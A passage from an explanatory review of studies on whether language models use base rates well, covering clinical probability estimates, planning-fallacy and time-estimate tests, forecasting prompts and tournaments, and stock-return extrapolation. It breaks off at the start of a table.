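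However, training text also includes medical articles that state the correct rate, and a model may learn it from those. This could be why the models that Plečko and colleagues tested did better when asked for a percentage than when the researchers inferred one from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Another possible explanation is that training pushes chat models towards a single confident answer. Scholten and colleagues did not test their theory with an experiment. A direct test would count how often an event appears in a model's training data and compare the model's estimate with both that count and the true rate.

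### Disease probabilities before and after a test

Medicine offers the best measurements, because researchers can often work out from published studies how common a disease is among patients with given symptoms. Doctors call this the pretest probability, and it is the base rate for interpreting a test result. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) ran GPT-4 100 times on each of five short cases that 553 clinicians had already answered in a survey. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) later gave the same cases to o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024 that reasons at length before it answers. The table shows the median estimates for four of the cases.

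| | Reference range | Clinicians | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before test | 25–42% | 80% | 72% | 70% |
| Pneumonia, after positive test | 46–65% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer, before test | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Breast cancer, after positive test | 3–9% | 50% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| Cardiac ischaemia, before test | 1–4.4% | 10% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Cardiac ischaemia, after positive test | 2–11% | 70% | 69% | 11% |
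| Urinary tract infection, before test | 0–1% | 20% | 26% | 15% |
| Urinary tract infection, after positive test | 0–8.3% | 80% | 90% | 90% |

The fifth case was a calculation with all the numbers supplied. GPT-4 gave the correct 2%, while the clinicians' median was 95%.

In every case, GPT-4's average error was smaller than the clinicians' both before the test and after a negative result. Rodman and colleagues point out that part of this advantage comes from consistency. Clinicians disagreed widely, and the most extreme answers raised their average error, whereas 100 runs of one model gave similar answers. In the urinary case, GPT-4's median estimate before the test was further from the truth than the clinicians', but its average error was lower.

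For ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart, GPT-4 gave a good base rate but still reached a bad answer. Its estimate started at 2.5%, inside the reference range, and rose to 69% after a positive stress test. That moves the odds from 1:39 to about 2.2:1, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 86, while the reference figures imply a ratio between 2 and 3. GPT-4 may have vastly overrated the test, or it may have dropped the base rate when the result came in. o1-preview's estimate rose from 5% to 11%, which implies a ratio of 2.3.

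GPT-4's median estimate for breast cancer after a positive test was 7.8%, which is inside the reference range but is also the answer to the textbook screening problem. A model that started from 1.4% and used that problem's test accuracy would have reached about 11%. GPT-4 may instead have repeated a number that was common in its training data.

Brodeur and colleagues write that o1-preview was superhuman in every experiment they ran, most of which were about diagnosis and treatment. These four cases only partly support that claim. After a positive test, the model's average error was about the same as the clinicians' for pneumonia, but for urinary infection it was 78 percentage points, compared with 62 for the clinicians. *Science* published the study on 30 April 2026, according to Smithsonian Magazine, long after OpenAI had replaced the model.

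Real records are harder for models than short cases. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, gave the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients to two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B. When asked how likely each patient was to have sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure, the models separated the sick from the healthy no better than chance. In the main version of the test, the probabilities the researchers derived from "yes" and "no" answers were all between 32% and 34%, although 43% of the patients had sepsis and only 11% had heart failure. Both models are weak by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about the estimates a patient would get today.

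### Which patients to compare with

The models got the urinary case wrong for a different reason. The question presented it as a urinary tract infection, but the patient had bacteria in the urine without symptoms, which is common and usually harmless. Rodman and colleagues note that some clinicians recognized this and GPT-4 did not. GPT-4's estimate of 26% before the test would have been more reasonable for patients with symptoms. A positive result should have barely changed the estimate, because the test detects bacteria that are present in both conditions, yet GPT-4 and o1-preview both went up to 90%. The wording of the question led them to use the wrong reference class. Patients who describe their own symptoms to a chatbot could easily mislead it in the same way, since they often begin with a diagnosis they already suspect.

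In that case one class was clearly wrong, but often two are defensible. One of Li and Rui's questions states that 15% of people in a city, and 20% of people in the neighbourhood where an attack took place, are at least 185 cm tall. The neighbourhood is the narrower class, but the attacker may have come from elsewhere, which is a reason to prefer the city. If a witness with 80% accuracy then said that the attacker was tall, the probability would be 41% with the city's rate and 50% with the neighbourhood's. Li and Rui's question had no witness. They accepted only 20% as the answer, and the strongest models gave it in 94% of runs. This shows that models tend to take the narrower class when a question gives both, but not how they choose when it gives neither, which is the usual situation for someone seeking advice.

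Doctors sometimes use a scoring rule to make this choice. The revised Geneva score, for example, sorts patients who may have a blood clot in the lungs into low, intermediate and high risk groups. Being over 65 adds 1 point, a heart rate of 95 or more adds 5, an earlier clot adds 3 and active cancer adds 2. A patient with all four has 11 points, the minimum for high risk.

Heston and Hwang (2026), in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, tested whether Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model much newer than those above, would sort patients into the same risk categories as the score. They listed the score's components without naming it and asked the model to weight them. The model returned the published points exactly all 20 times. They then described all 384 possible patients and asked for a one-word risk category. When the description mentioned every finding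 as present or absent, the model agreed with the score for 41.7% of patients and put 24% of the high-risk patients in the low-risk group. When the description listed only the findings that were present, agreement rose to 62.6%, and the share of high-risk patients put in the low-risk group fell to 1.4%.

Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because Heston and Hwang compared the model with a score rather than with patients' outcomes, and did not ask it which totals counted as high or low. Asking for a one-word answer also made the model less likely to write out the sum. But different thresholds can't explain why about a quarter of the patients changed category when the researchers repeated the question, or why adding a risk factor lowered the category in 2% to 3% of comparisons. Although the model had learned the rule perfectly and often named it, a user could not rely on it to place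 a particular patient in the right group.

### Searching the web and counting cases

The only direct evidence on whether web search helps models recall base rates is a small test by Plečko and colleagues. They took 11 tasks on which GPT-4.1 had scored 0 and let it search the web for each question. It scored 0 on all 11 again, even though many base rates are easy to find online.

That is discouraging but less conclusive than it sounds. Scores can't go below zero, so an estimate could improve a great deal and still score nothing. If the true rate is 10%, a model that moves from 60% to 25% gets 0 both times. These were also among the harder tasks, which combine several characteristics. A health agency may publish diabetes rates by age, but it is much less likely that a search will find rates by age, sex, weight and smoking together. A model would have to download the survey data and calculate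 the rate, or use the rate for a broader group and state that it did so.

Users sometimes have a record of past cases, such as which orders arrived late, but not the base rate. The model then only has to count the cases, but it can miscount them. Zaroukian, in *Exploring Cognitive Biases in LLM Predictions*, told GPT-4o mini about 100 coin flips or 100 draws from a bag of black and white balls, with one outcome occurring 70 times and the other 30. Some prompts gave the totals and others listed all 100 results. Given the list, the model usually either miscounted or described the outcomes as roughly equal. One miscount was 62 black and 48 white balls, which adds up to 110.

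Zaroukian also asked the model to predict further flips or draws. When predicting only one, it nearly always chose the more common outcome, which is the best strategy. When predicting the next ten, it chose that outcome only 81% of the time with coins and 84% with balls, although choosing it every time would be right most often. Giving the totals made no consistent difference to these predictions. GPT-4o mini was a small, cheap model even when Zaroukian tested it in November 2024, and a current model that can run code would avoid the miscount by counting with a program.

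## Estimates of time and cost

People who ask a chatbot how long a renovation or a piece of software will take usually describe their plan and leave out how similar projects went. The chatbot then has to find a base rate and weigh it against the plan, which probably has an earlier finish date. Psychologists have measured how much people underestimate when they plan their own projects, but researchers have only partly measured whether language models do better.

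### How far people underestimate

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only 29.7% finished by the date they had given. The averages leave out four students who still had not finished two semesters later, so the true average delay was longer.

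The researchers also asked the students when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. The average answer was 48.6 days, which was still too short, and just under half of the students finished even by that date. Their ordinary predictions nevertheless had a correlation of .77 with the actual times, so students who expected to take longer generally did. The error was mainly that the students as a group predicted times about three weeks too short.

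In later experiments, people who thought aloud while predicting talked mostly about how they would do the task and rarely about how long earlier tasks had taken. They also blamed their past delays on outside causes that were unlikely to recur. When Buehler and colleagues told people to connect relevant past experiences with the new prediction, the optimistic bias disappeared. People who predicted someone else's finishing time made more use of that person's past, and they overestimated how long the task would take. An AI assistant also predicts for someone else, so it might avoid the optimistic bias in the same way, but only if it knows or asks about the user's past projects.

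Large construction projects show the same error. In 1957, planners expected the Sydney Opera House to open early in 1963 and cost $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. Montreal's mayor promised a retractable stadium roof for the 1976 Olympics and put the cost of the whole event at $120 million. The roof alone cost $120 million and wasn't finished until 1989. Buehler and colleagues chose these cases because they are notorious, so the cases don't show how large a typical overrun is. Promoters of public projects may also understate costs on purpose to win approval, whereas the students had little reason to mislead an interviewer.

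### Telling a model that similar projects ran late

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases, including the planning fallacy. They used 200 business scenarios and wrote five versions of each test for every scenario, which makes 1,000 tests per bias. The planning-fallacy test has four steps:

1. The model reads about a manager who must allot time to a project.
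2. It chooses the percentage of time that the project needs, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.
3. In a separate conversation, it reads the same situation with one addition, the percentage by which similar projects ran over, and chooses again.
4. The researchers compare the two answers and calculate a score between −1 and 1. A positive score means that the model added too little time after learning about the overruns, which they count as the planning fallacy. A negative score means the opposite.

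The average over all 20 models was −0.02, and 14 of them scored below zero. The table gives a selection.

| Model | Average planning-fallacy score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.16 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −0.08 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.02 |
| WizardLM-2 7B | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.20 |
| Answers chosen at random | −0.05 |

Only three models scored above 0.1, and all three are small. The larger models of 2024 therefore did not, on average, stay too close to their first allotment when told that similar projects had run late. But random answers, shown in the last row, also score close to zero because large errors in both directions cancel out. An average near zero thus does not show that a model adjusted sensibly each time.

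How much a model should add is also unclear. Suppose it first allots 40% of the available time and then learns that similar projects took 50% longer than planned. If the 40% included no allowance for delay, the new figure should be 60%. If it did include one, the model should add less, and perhaps nothing. A model that took the outside view from the start could therefore appear to commit the planning fallacy. The published description of the test doesn't specify how large an increase counts as enough.

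More importantly, the test measures whether a model updates its estimate but not whether the estimate is accurate, because the projects are invented and have no actual duration. Malberg and colleagues say that using true completion times was not feasible. A model that goes from 10% to 15% has updated in the same proportion as one that goes from 40% to 60%, but at most one of them can be right about the same project. The second prompt also gives the model the record of similar projects, so the test doesn't check whether the model would ask for that record before estimating, a step that Kahneman's curriculum team missed.

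### Models' forecasts of their own running time

Researchers can easily check a model's estimates of how long its own tasks will take, since a computer can time them. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing a short program or a summary, and then timed them. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models underestimated, with medians of 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual duration, and their estimates did not correlate significantly with the actual times.

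Garikaparthi argues that models are trained on a lot of text about how long tasks take people but have no information about their own speed, which depends on hardware and network delays not described in the prompt. This would explain why the larger models predicted minutes for work that took seconds. They would be using the wrong reference class, human work instead of their own.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, ran a larger test on much newer models, using 222 tasks in areas such as programming, office software and research. The models worked as agents, meaning they could use tools and continue on their own until they judged the task finished. Each model forecast its running time in minutes, and the actual time came from a separate run with no time limit.

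| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too high | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median actual time | 6 min | 10 min | 13 min |
| Average ratio of forecast to actual time | about 3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Typical size of a miss, in either direction | 3.8 times | 2.9 times | 2.6 times |

Fable 5.1 and Astra had only a modest overall bias, but their individual forecasts were poor. They typically missed by a factor of 2.6, so a task forecast to take 15 minutes could easily take 6 minutes or 39. Both models did much better than GPT-5 did in Garikaparthi's test, although the comparison is loose because Garikaparthi's single-answer tasks took at most 90 seconds.

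Ofengenden and Andriushchenko describe the pattern as the reverse of the planning fallacy, which is right about the direction of the error, but the causes are probably different. A student who underestimates how long a thesis will take usually remembers handing in earlier work late. A model starting a new session normally has no record of how long its earlier runs took, so it has no base rate of its own to neglect. We therefore can't infer from these results that models would also overestimate how long a task will take a person.

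In a preliminary study, Fable 5's time estimates for a skilled professional were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Someone who asks how long a website will take to build should therefore say who will build it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did not compare the estimates for professionals with how long professionals actually took.

### Estimates for people's tasks

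None of these three experiments compares a model's estimate of how long a person's task will take with the time the person took, which is the comparison that matters most for advice. None tests estimates of cost either. The experiments therefore don't show whether a model would have told the thesis students to expect 34 days or 56.

Research on software planning is related, but it usually measures something other than time or cost. Many software teams rate each task in story points, which *Story Point Estimation Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a relative measure of effort without a unit. A task with eight points should need more work than one with three, but the points don't correspond to a fixed number of hours. A model could therefore rank every task correctly without being able to predict when the project will end. If the target is the number of points the team chose before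 starting, a model can also score well by reproducing the team's mistakes.

A direct test would need descriptions of real tasks, the workers' own forecasts and records of how long the tasks took. Researchers could then give a model each description and see whether its estimate was closer to the actual time than the worker's. A trial by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, collected all three kinds of data, though for a different purpose.

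### METR's trial with software developers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each task. Most of the developers used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time.

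The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts were even more optimistic than the developers, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers still made this mistake after the study, estimating that AI had saved them 20% of their time. This is probably because a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. People can therefore use AI for many hours without learning how much time it saves. Like the thesis students, however, the developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts correlated .64 with the actual times when they could use AI and .59 when they could not.

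The slowdown is out of date and was never a general result. Becker and colleagues warned that it came from experts working on large, mature projects they knew very well, and that AI might save a lot of time on new or unfamiliar code. In August 2025, METR began a second trial using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero and extend from a large saving to a 9% slowdown.

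METR considers even these figures unreliable and thinks the true saving is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI on half of their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, presumably the ones where AI helped most. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

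Neither trial tested a model's estimates, but both show why it is hard to find a good reference class for software projects that use AI. A team planning such a project needs to know how long similar teams took with similar tools. Records from before 2025 reflect a different way of working, and the tools have changed several times since then. An assistant that confidently estimates how much time AI will save may only be repeating the kind of expectation that these developers and experts got wrong.

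### Correcting a plan by regression

When a suitable class does exist, Kahneman and Tversky's correction combines it with the plan. It starts from the average outcome in the class and moves towards the plan only as far as such plans have predicted outcomes in the past:

corrected estimate = class mean + predictive correlation × (plan − class mean)

The predictive correlation is 0 if plans reveal nothing about which projects finish sooner, and 1 if they predict outcomes perfectly. Suppose that similar projects took 15 months on average, that the user's plan says 6 months, and that the correlation is 0.3. The corrected estimate is

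15 + 0.3 × (6 − 15) = 15 − 2.7 = 12.3 months.

This version of the formula undercorrects for the planning fallacy because it assumes that plans are right on average. It therefore treats a plan of 6 months as a sign of an unusually quick project. If everyone in the class is optimistic, 6 months may be an ordinary plan for a project that takes 15. The thesis students, for example, predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, so the best estimate for a student who predicted 33.9 days is 55.5. The formula gives 55.5 + 0.77 × (33.9 − 55.5), or about 39 days, which removes only 5 of the 22 days of optimism.

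The remedy is to compare the plan with the average plan in the class, not the average outcome. If earlier plans averaged 8 months, the user's 6-month plan is only 2 months shorter than usual. If plans and outcomes vary by about the same amount, the estimate becomes 15 + 0.3 × (6 − 8), or 14.4 months.

An AI assistant can do this arithmetic easily. The harder question is where the numbers come from.

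| Input | What an assistant could use | What it might invent |
|---|---|---|
| Class mean (15 months) | The user's own records or published data on finished projects | A round number with no identifiable source |
| Plan (6 months) | The user's figure | A schedule of its own that is just as optimistic |
| Average earlier plan (8 months) | Dated forecasts from the same projects | A guess, or nothing, which leaves the optimism in |
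| Predictive correlation (0.3) | Forecasts paired with outcomes for many projects | Any plausible decimal |

In the simple formula, a one-month error in the class mean changes the answer by 0.7 months, while a one-month error in the plan changes it by 0.3. The evidence on recalled population rates suggests that a model's unaided figure for a narrow class is not very trustworthy. The class mean also leaves out projects that never finished, which were 40% of the teams that Kahneman's expert remembered, so the assistant should give the chance of failure separately.

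The correlation is the easiest input to make up, because few organizations keep the records needed to calculate it and few users could tell that a figure was wrong. Borrowing one from research is also risky, because the .77 comes from students who had only weeks of work left and the figures of about .6 come from two-hour tasks in familiar code. The correlation is probably much lower for a long project that has not started. With .77 in place of 0.3, the same formula gives 8.1 months instead of 12.3, which would mostly keep the user's plan while appearing to correct it.

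A single corrected figure also doesn't show how uncertain the forecast still is. If completion times in the class have a standard deviation of 5 months, and planned times have a correlation of 0.3 with actual times, knowing the plan reduces the standard deviation only to 5 × √(1 − 0.3²), or 4.8 months. An assistant that answers "about 12 months" should therefore add that 8 or 17 months would be unsurprising.

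## Base rates in models' forecasts of real events

Researchers can score a forecast of an election or an interest rate once the outcome is known, which they could not do with the invented projects in the planning-fallacy test. Questions about real events rarely state a base rate, so a model again has to find one and decide how far to adjust its forecast from that rate given the latest news.

### Telling a model to start from the base rate

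If models have learned useful base rates but don't use them by default, adding one sentence to the prompt might be enough to change that. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, compared 38 prompts on four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. They used 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that scores forecasts by people and models. All the questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. One asked whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea before the end of the year, and another whether a French airport would be warmer a week later.

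The control prompt asked only for a probability, and the other 37 reworded or added to it. "Base Rate First" asked how often similar events had happened and told the model to adjust that figure for the case at hand. "Frequency-Based Reasoning" asked, "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?" "Multiple Reference Classes" asked for the rates in several classes and their weighted average. "Bayesian Reasoning" told the model to start from a prior probability and give an updated one after each piece of information about the case.

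| Prompt | Change in Brier score, main analysis | Change in Brier score, simpler analysis | Average distance of forecasts from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-Based Reasoning | −0.014 | −0.019* | 15.2 points |
| Base Rate First | −0.011 | −0.016* | 15.9 points |
| Multiple Reference Classes | −0.004 | −0.009 | 13.9 points |
| Control | – | – | 13.4 points |
| Bayesian Reasoning | +0.030* | +0.025* | 19.9 points |

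A negative change is an improvement, and an asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts. The two analyses differ in how they treat repeated questions. Each prompt produced nearly 400 forecasts, but from only 100 questions put to four models. A prompt that happens to suit one question will probably suit it for all four models. The simpler analysis treats these as four separate successes. The main analysis accounts for the repetition, so it deserves more weight.

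In the main analysis, the z-score for Base Rate First is −2.07, which on its own would give a p-value of about 0.04. But with 37 prompts, we would expect one or two results like that even if none of the prompts had any effect. The improvement in Brier score is also small, at 0.011. For an event that doesn't happen, a forecaster would gain that much by saying just under 44% instead of 45%. The models had plenty of room for larger gains, since their average Brier scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

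Even this small gain may have little to do with base rates. Base Rate First lowered the average forecast from 45.3% to 42.8%. If most of the events did not happen, as with Crimea, a prompt that lowers every forecast will improve the score whether or not the model uses base rates. But this is probably not the whole explanation, because a later prompt combining Base Rate First with Frequency-Based Reasoning lowered the average to 38.4% and improved the score by only 0.004.

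That prompt was one of 18 in a second study, most of them longer combinations like those people use in practice. Schoenegger and colleagues ran them on the same 100 questions and added two models that reason before answering, o1 and o1-mini. None of the prompts reliably improved accuracy. Base Rate First and a prompt to reason step by step had each gained 0.011 in the first study, but combining them gained nothing. A prompt that combined all the promising ideas from research on human judgment, including base rates, lists of pros and cons and imagined failures, gained 0.009, which was not significant. We would expect this if the earlier gains were partly luck, since the researchers chose the components because they had scored well in the first study.

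### Why a prompt about Bayes' rule might hurt

The evidence that the Bayesian Reasoning prompt makes forecasts worse is much stronger than the evidence that the Base Rate First prompt improves them. The harm is surprising because both prompts start from a base rate. The main difference is that the Bayesian prompt asks for a new estimate after every piece of information. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the probabilistic reasoning.

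This can go wrong through double counting. The models received no news, so every "piece of information" came from the same memory as the prior. Suppose a model starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and lists three reasons to expect the event, each of which doubles the odds. If the reasons are independent, the odds rise to 8 to 4, or 67%, but if all three describe the same fact, the odds should double only once, to 2 to 4, or 33%. If the event doesn't happen, the 67% forecast has a Brier score of 0.44 and the 33% forecast has a score of 0.11.

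The results fit this account, although Schoenegger and colleagues did not test it. The Bayesian prompt moved forecasts further from 50% than any other prompt did. Forecasts far from 50% are good when the forecaster has strong evidence, but these models had very little. In the second study, the only prompt that significantly harmed accuracy in the main analysis, raising the Brier score by 0.023, also asked for repeated updating without new facts. It told the model to invent two or three related statements, give new odds assuming each was true, and then settle on final odds.

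The starting base rate may also have been wrong. When Li and Rui had GPT-4o work through Bayes' rule for the graduate student Adam, it used a much higher base rate than it gave when asked for the base rate alone. A model may inflate its prior in the same way after reading a question about a dramatic event.

Bayes' rule is still sound, and models apply it well when the question supplies the numbers. But the rule needs a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, and a question about Crimea doesn't supply them. A model that invents these ratios can do more harm with several careful-looking steps than with one rough adjustment.

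### What the makers of forecasting bots report

Metaculus, a platform where people forecast public events, has run tournaments since 2024 for bots, programs that use language models to research and answer the questions without human help. After each tournament, Metaculus asks the makers how they built their bots, and prize winners have to reply.

In the autumn 2025 survey, 40% of the top 15 prize winners said their bots explicitly and rigorously calculated base rates, compared with 7% of the bottom half of the winners. Among winners, the correlation between calculating base rates and score was .38 (p = 0.032). For several reasons, these results should not be read as cause and effect, although they seem to be good evidence for the outside view.

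The percentages amount to only about six bots against one. Metaculus also compared many features, so some were bound to correlate with the score by chance. The makers who calculated base rates may also have done other things better. The top 15 spent about $1.40 on each question, while the bottom half spent about $0.50. A maker with the time and money to build a base-rate step probably also paid for more searches and more forecasts per question, and any of these could have produced the higher score.

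The correlation did not reappear in the next survey, Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* for spring 2026, where it was .02 between explicit base rates and the score across 41 bots (p = 0.907). The spring survey was not an exact repeat, because the autumn figure compared winners only with each other. But the correlation for the autumn survey's strongest predictor among winners, a cap on how close a forecast could go to 0% or 100%, also fell, from .48 to −.03. None of the 33 features in the spring survey had a significant correlation after correction. Metaculus expects many of them to be confounded and treats the results as a source of hypotheses.

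A correlation of zero doesn't show that base rates are useless either. A bot maker who answers "no" may be using a model that considers base rates anyway. Metaculus's own bots, for instance, are prompted to consider what will happen if nothing changes and to give that outcome extra weight, though the prompt never mentions base rates. For a question about whether something will change within a few months, this works as a rough base rate. Measuring what an explicit calculation adds would require running the same bot on the same questions with and without it.

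### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus also pays a team of ten people with excellent records, called Pros, to answer some of the same questions. It compares their combined forecast with that of the ten best bots, which it picks by their results on other questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the whole series of scores. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

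| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The score is logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question where the Pros gave the actual outcome an 80% chance, a bot team scoring −20 would have given it about 65%, and a team scoring −1.25 about 79%. The bots therefore went from clearly worse than the Pros to nearly equal within a year. The summer gap of 0.26 is far from significant (p = 0.935), but the p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points in either direction, so either team could be somewhat better. The small improvement since spring could easily be chance.

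The individual results favour people more than the team results do. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in summer Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. The bot team benefits from averaging and from leaving out weak bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding the weaker bots made the combined forecast much worse. The near-tie applies to the best ten bots as a team, and a bot picked at random would do considerably worse.

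### The parity announcement

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made a similar claim based on a different test. The best AI system, from Cassi AI, ranked slightly above the median forecast of superforecasters, who were among the most accurate participants in earlier forecasting tournaments, on questions from prediction markets and other forecasting platforms. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall, with one-sided p-values between 0.14 and 0.16.

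Half of the questions in each round come from prediction platforms, and the other half are generated automatically from data series such as share prices, temperatures and records of armed conflict. On the data questions, 17 AI systems ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks models may have an advantage there because looking up data and establishing base rates helps on these questions. For example, a forecaster can estimate how likely an airport is to be warmer next week by counting how often that has happened at the same time of year, and a program can do this for hundreds of questions. The platform questions more often concern unusual events with few precedents.

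The comparison has a serious weakness, which the institute acknowledges. The institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, so it compares new systems with old human forecasts on different questions and adjusts statistically for difficulty. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, adds that those forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

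A more important objection for the question of base rates is that ForecastBench showed forecasters the current market price on the platform questions. The price is a forecast in which other people have combined past frequencies with the latest news, so a system could do well by repeating it without finding a base rate of its own. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, therefore calculated the score someone would get by copying the price. The scale is derived from the Brier score, but higher scores are better.

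| Forecast on platform questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Always saying 50% | 50 |
| Plain models without the market price | 51.5 |
| Plain models with the market price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of the 527 AI and human entries with enough data, 442 did significantly worse than the price they saw. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the price when Dominus tested it on its own. The superforecasters saw the prices too, so the comparison isn't unfair to them on that account, but the scores measure both how well a forecaster forecasts and how well it uses a price.

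Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test that clearly shows the dependence on prices. An AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. In its reasoning for one decision, it listed two market trackers as the anchors for its "outside view". An outside view would usually be based on how often the Fed had cut rates in similar conditions. The system's choice was reasonable, because a market price is often a better guide than that frequency. But there is no prediction market on whether a particular user's restaurant will survive, so a model would need an actual base rate to answer that question.

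### A forecasting system and a chat assistant

The systems at the top of these leaderboards are very different from an ordinary chatbot. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes them as leading models inside a scaffold, a program that takes the model through a long research process with prompts and tools. They are slower and cost more than a normal chat. Cassi's system, for example, breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for current information and discards what is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final number.

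The scaffold gives the model many chances to find a base rate that it would miss in a quick answer. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, argues that the main advantage of AI forecasters is that they can ground almost every part of a forecast in historical base rates, which would take a person too long. For a question about an Ethiopian election, a system from the company Preseen read official results in Amharic. de Neufville works with Preseen, so he has a stake in the argument, but a year earlier he had written that models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He also says the systems still sometimes misapply probability or are too confident.

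The spring 2026 tournament suggests that the scaffold matters. Metaculus entered its own simple bots, which gave a model a summary of recent news and one standard prompt. In earlier tournaments, one of these bots had always reached the top ten. In spring, none did, and only one made the top twenty. That bot used GPT-5.1, and some of its competitors used newer models, so the scaffold was not the only difference.

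ForecastBench's plain models, which had neither tools nor the market price, had a typical score of 51.5 on platform questions, barely better than forecasting 50% every time. Many of these models are now old, and current chatbots can usually search the web, so a current chatbot's forecasts are probably better than theirs but worse than Cassi's. None of these tournaments tests ordinary chats directly. They also score systems that forecast alone, so they don't show how well people forecast with an assistant's help.

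### Past stock returns

The evidence is less favourable for questions about shares, which investors often ask chatbots. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave GPT-4o the weekly returns of ten unnamed stocks over 12 weeks and asked it to rank them by expected return the following week. They repeated this for 1,283 contests that people had already entered on Forcerank, a website for ranking stocks.

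GPT-4o predicted that stocks that had recently done well would keep doing well. It gave the latest week more than ten times as much weight as the week before, while people gave it about three times as much. The stocks actually tended to reverse slightly, so the model tended to rank them in the wrong order. This mistake closely resembles base-rate neglect, and smaller models also made it on the simulated series that Bini and colleagues used.

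The ranking task exaggerates the problem somewhat. A forecaster who believed that past returns barely predict next week's would still have to rank the ten stocks, and the model had only past returns to use, while people in the contests could also read the news. But GPT-4o presented its rankings as more than guesses, reporting an average confidence of 73%, and taking that confidence into account did not make the rankings more accurate.

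Chen and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. The model extrapolated just as much in contests held after its training data ended, so it wasn't recalling what had happened. It did the same when the researchers relabelled the returns as changes in cash flow. When they asked about the American stock market as a whole, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave forecasts similar to GPT-4o's.

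They then tried to correct the error by prompting GPT-4o to think step by step, to use a statistical model, or to avoid known behavioural biases. The best prompt, which reduced the extrapolation by roughly 30%, came from having the model reflect on a well-known paper about investors who extrapolate and then rewrite its own instructions. Under every prompt, the model still predicted that recent winners would do better. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, a summary of a talk by Green, notes that models make these errors even though they can explain the research on them.

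In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o for numbers instead of rankings, which removes the problem of forced choices. They picked 500 cases, each one stock in one month between 1926 and 2023. They gave the model up to ten years of the stock's monthly returns and asked for the next month's expected return, along with a low and a high figure that the actual return should fall between 80% of the time.

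| | Average monthly return |
|---|---|
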